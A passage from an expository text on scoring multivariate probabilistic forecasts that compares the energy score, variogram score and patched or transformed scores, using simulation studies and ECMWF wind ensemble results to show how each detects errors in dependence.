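For a point forecast, $X$ and $X'$ coincide, so the logarithm of their distance is minus infinity and the penalty is infinite. The plug-in estimator also gives an infinite penalty because it compares each ensemble member with itself. Unlike the energy score, this limit therefore cannot be used to grade deterministic and probabilistic forecasters on one scale.

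### Simulations based on financial data

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, reached a different conclusion using more realistic models. They used daily data on eight exchange rates, eight interest rates and eight commodity indices, and fitted eight forecasting models to each set. Some of the models assume that tomorrow resembles the historical record, while others let volatility change from day to day. For dates three months apart, they treated each model in turn as the truth, drew 5,000 outcomes from it and scored all eight models against those outcomes.

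Their main measure is the error rate, the share of single outcomes for which a wrong model scores better than the true one. In one set of results, the true model lets both volatilities and correlations change over time:

| Score | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Variogram score, $p=0.5$ | 31–32% |
| Variogram score, $p=1$, and energy score | 39–42% |
| Variogram score, $p=2$ | 50–54% |

When scores were averaged over 100 outcomes, the energy score also ranked a wrong model above the correct one more often than the variogram scores with $p=0.5$ and $p=1$ did. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the variogram score with $p=0.5$ performs best in most settings.

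They also computed the average ratio of a model's score to the true model's score, which was 1.23 for the energy score, 2.79 for the variogram score with $p=0.5$, and 78 for the variogram score with $p=2$. The variogram score with $p=2$ had by far the highest ratio but also the worst error rate, because a few enormous values dominate its average. This supports Ziel and Berk's point that large relative differences don't imply reliable rankings.

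The error rate ignores the size of the score differences. A score can rank the wrong model first on 40% of days and still identify the true model quickly if the differences on those days are small. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't report Diebold–Mariano tests, which would account for the size of the differences. Average daily changes in these markets are close to zero, so the models probably differed little in their means, and the variogram score's inability to detect a common shift would hardly have mattered. The study is good evidence for adding a variogram score with $p=0.5$ when forecasts differ mainly in spread and dependence, but it isn't a reason to drop the energy score.

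Recent studies often report other scores alongside the energy score. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) also uses the variogram score, a version of the Dawid–Sebastiani score and four kinds of rank histogram. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* uses the energy score as its main measure and adds the variogram score because the energy score can miss wrong dependence between variables.

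Even together, the energy score and the variogram score may not show clearly whether a better model of dependence improves a forecast. *WIRED* (2026), which presents a method for forecasting several time series together, replaced its dependence model with simpler ones on simulated data. A static version worsened the energy score by 0.00002 ± 0.00003, which is within the uncertainty, and the variogram score by 0.00006 ± 0.00004, which is slightly outside it. A rolling-window version improved the variogram score by 0.00001 ± 0.00005, also within the uncertainty. Either the more elaborate dependence model adds little, or both scores are barely sensitive to what it adds.

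### Maps and other forecasts with many coordinates

Wrong dependence is harder to detect in forecasts of whole maps. When maps have many nearly independent parts, the squared distance between two maps stays close to its average, which depends on the means and variances but not on the correlations. The correlations affect only how much the distance fluctuates.

A short calculation shows how much influence they keep. Let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of $\lVert V\rVert^2$ for a random vector $V$. When $v$ is small compared with $m^2$,

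$$E\lVert V\rVert\approx\sqrt m\,\Bigl(1-\frac{v}{8m^2}\Bigr).$$

Suppose that the forecast and the truth are normal with the same mean and the same total variance $T$, but with covariances $\hat\Sigma_{ij}$ and $\Sigma_{ij}$. Putting the approximation into the formula for the energy distance gives the loss relative to the ideal score:

$$\frac{1}{8T^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(\hat\Sigma_{ij}-\Sigma_{ij}\bigr)^2.$$

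If every variance is 1, this is one eighth of the squared error in the correlations, averaged over all pairs of cells. On a large map most pairs are far apart, and their correlations are near zero in both the forecast and the truth. A serious error in the correlation between neighbours therefore barely changes the average. The energy score remains more sensitive if the error also affects distant pairs, as in Pinson and Tastu's example of $n$ equal quantities.

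The most variable coordinates dominate the formula because it contains covariances. An error in the correlation between two coordinates with a standard deviation of 3 counts 81 times as much as the same error between two with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each coordinate by a fixed typical size, as is done for variables with different units, removes this imbalance.

In *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025) used a grid of 20 by 20 cells to test whether the energy score detects wrong dependence. The true field is normal with variance 1, and the correlation between cells at distance $h$ is $e^{-h/3}$. Four wrong forecasts have the right marginals, but each has one error in its dependence: correlations that fade too quickly with distance, correlations that fade too slowly, a field that is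 too rough, or a field that is too smooth. Pic and colleagues scored each forecast on 500 outcomes, using 100 members per forecast. The energy score did not significantly separate the rough and smooth forecasts from the truth.

According to the approximate formula, a forecast whose correlation fades as $e^{-h}$ instead of $e^{-h/3}$ worsens the energy score by only about 0.2%. The forecast that is too smooth, with correlations of $e^{-h^2/9}$, worsens it by less than 0.1%. This rises to 0.4% if we score only two neighbouring cells, which the smooth forecast gives a correlation of 0.89 instead of 0.72.

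### Scoring patches and transformed fields

Pic and colleagues use this advantage of small regions in the patched energy score, which averages the energy scores of small square patches of the map. It equals the average CRPS when each patch is a single cell, and the ordinary energy score when one patch covers the whole map. In the simulation, it significantly separated the truth from all four wrong forecasts at every patch size they tried. It was still less sensitive than the variogram score, and it ignores dependence between cells that never share a patch.

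The patched score is an example of a general method. An evaluator can apply any function $T$ to both the forecast and the outcome and then use a proper score:

$$S_T(F,y)=S\bigl(T(F),T(y)\bigr),$$

where $T(F)$ is the distribution of $T(X)$ for a draw $X$ from the forecast. The result is proper because a forecaster who issues the true distribution also gets the distribution of $T$ right. It is strictly proper only if $S$ is strictly proper and $T$ loses no information, which rules out most simple summaries. Sums of proper scores with positive weights are proper too, and one strictly proper score makes the whole sum strictly proper. An evaluator can therefore add scores for particular features to the energy score without giving up its guarantee.

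The choice of $T$ determines which faults the score can detect. Pic and colleagues measure roughness by subtracting the sum of one diagonal from the sum of the other in every two-by-two block of cells. Their score for the average size of these differences detected all four wrong forecasts, and it responded more strongly to wrong smoothness than the variogram score did. Their score would miss an error that affects only dependence between distant places.

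Other functions summarise a whole area. To score the total rainfall over a river basin, for example, the evaluator adds up the cells of each ensemble member and applies the CRPS to the totals. *An Interpretable Low-Rank State-Space Model for Multi-Horizon Simulation* (2026), which simulates regional temperature maps, applies the CRPS to the share of the region that is unusually warm. It also computes the energy and variogram scores, but only on 512 selected cells.

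Averaging over patches also reduces what meteorologists call the double penalty. If a point forecast puts a storm one cell away from where it occurs, it is wrong in two cells, while a forecast with no storm is wrong in only one. The forecast with the misplaced storm is therefore √2 times as far from the outcome. Averaged over a patch that contains both cells, the forecast with the misplaced storm is correct and the one with no storm is too low. But large errors within a patch don't show up in its average if they cancel each other.

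Pic and colleagues also applied these scores to real five-day-ahead forecasts of wind over central Europe. The raw forecasts were ECMWF ensembles of 11 members. Two corrected versions had identical marginals, so they differed only in dependence. Both arranged evenly spaced quantiles of the corrected marginals into maps. Ensemble copula coupling ordered the values at each place as in the raw ensemble, while the Schaake shuffle took the order from past weather.

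Over 1,045 forecasts, ensemble copula coupling had better energy and variogram scores than the Schaake shuffle. The Schaake shuffle had a significantly better patched energy score, computed on patches of three by three cells, and a better roughness score. Pic and colleagues conclude that ensemble copula coupling describes dependence better over long distances and the Schaake shuffle describes it better over short ones. Even the raw forecast had a better roughness score than ensemble copula coupling, although its marginals were worse. A wind-farm operator whose turbines all stand within a few cells would therefore do better with the Schaake shuffle, despite its worse energy score for the whole map.
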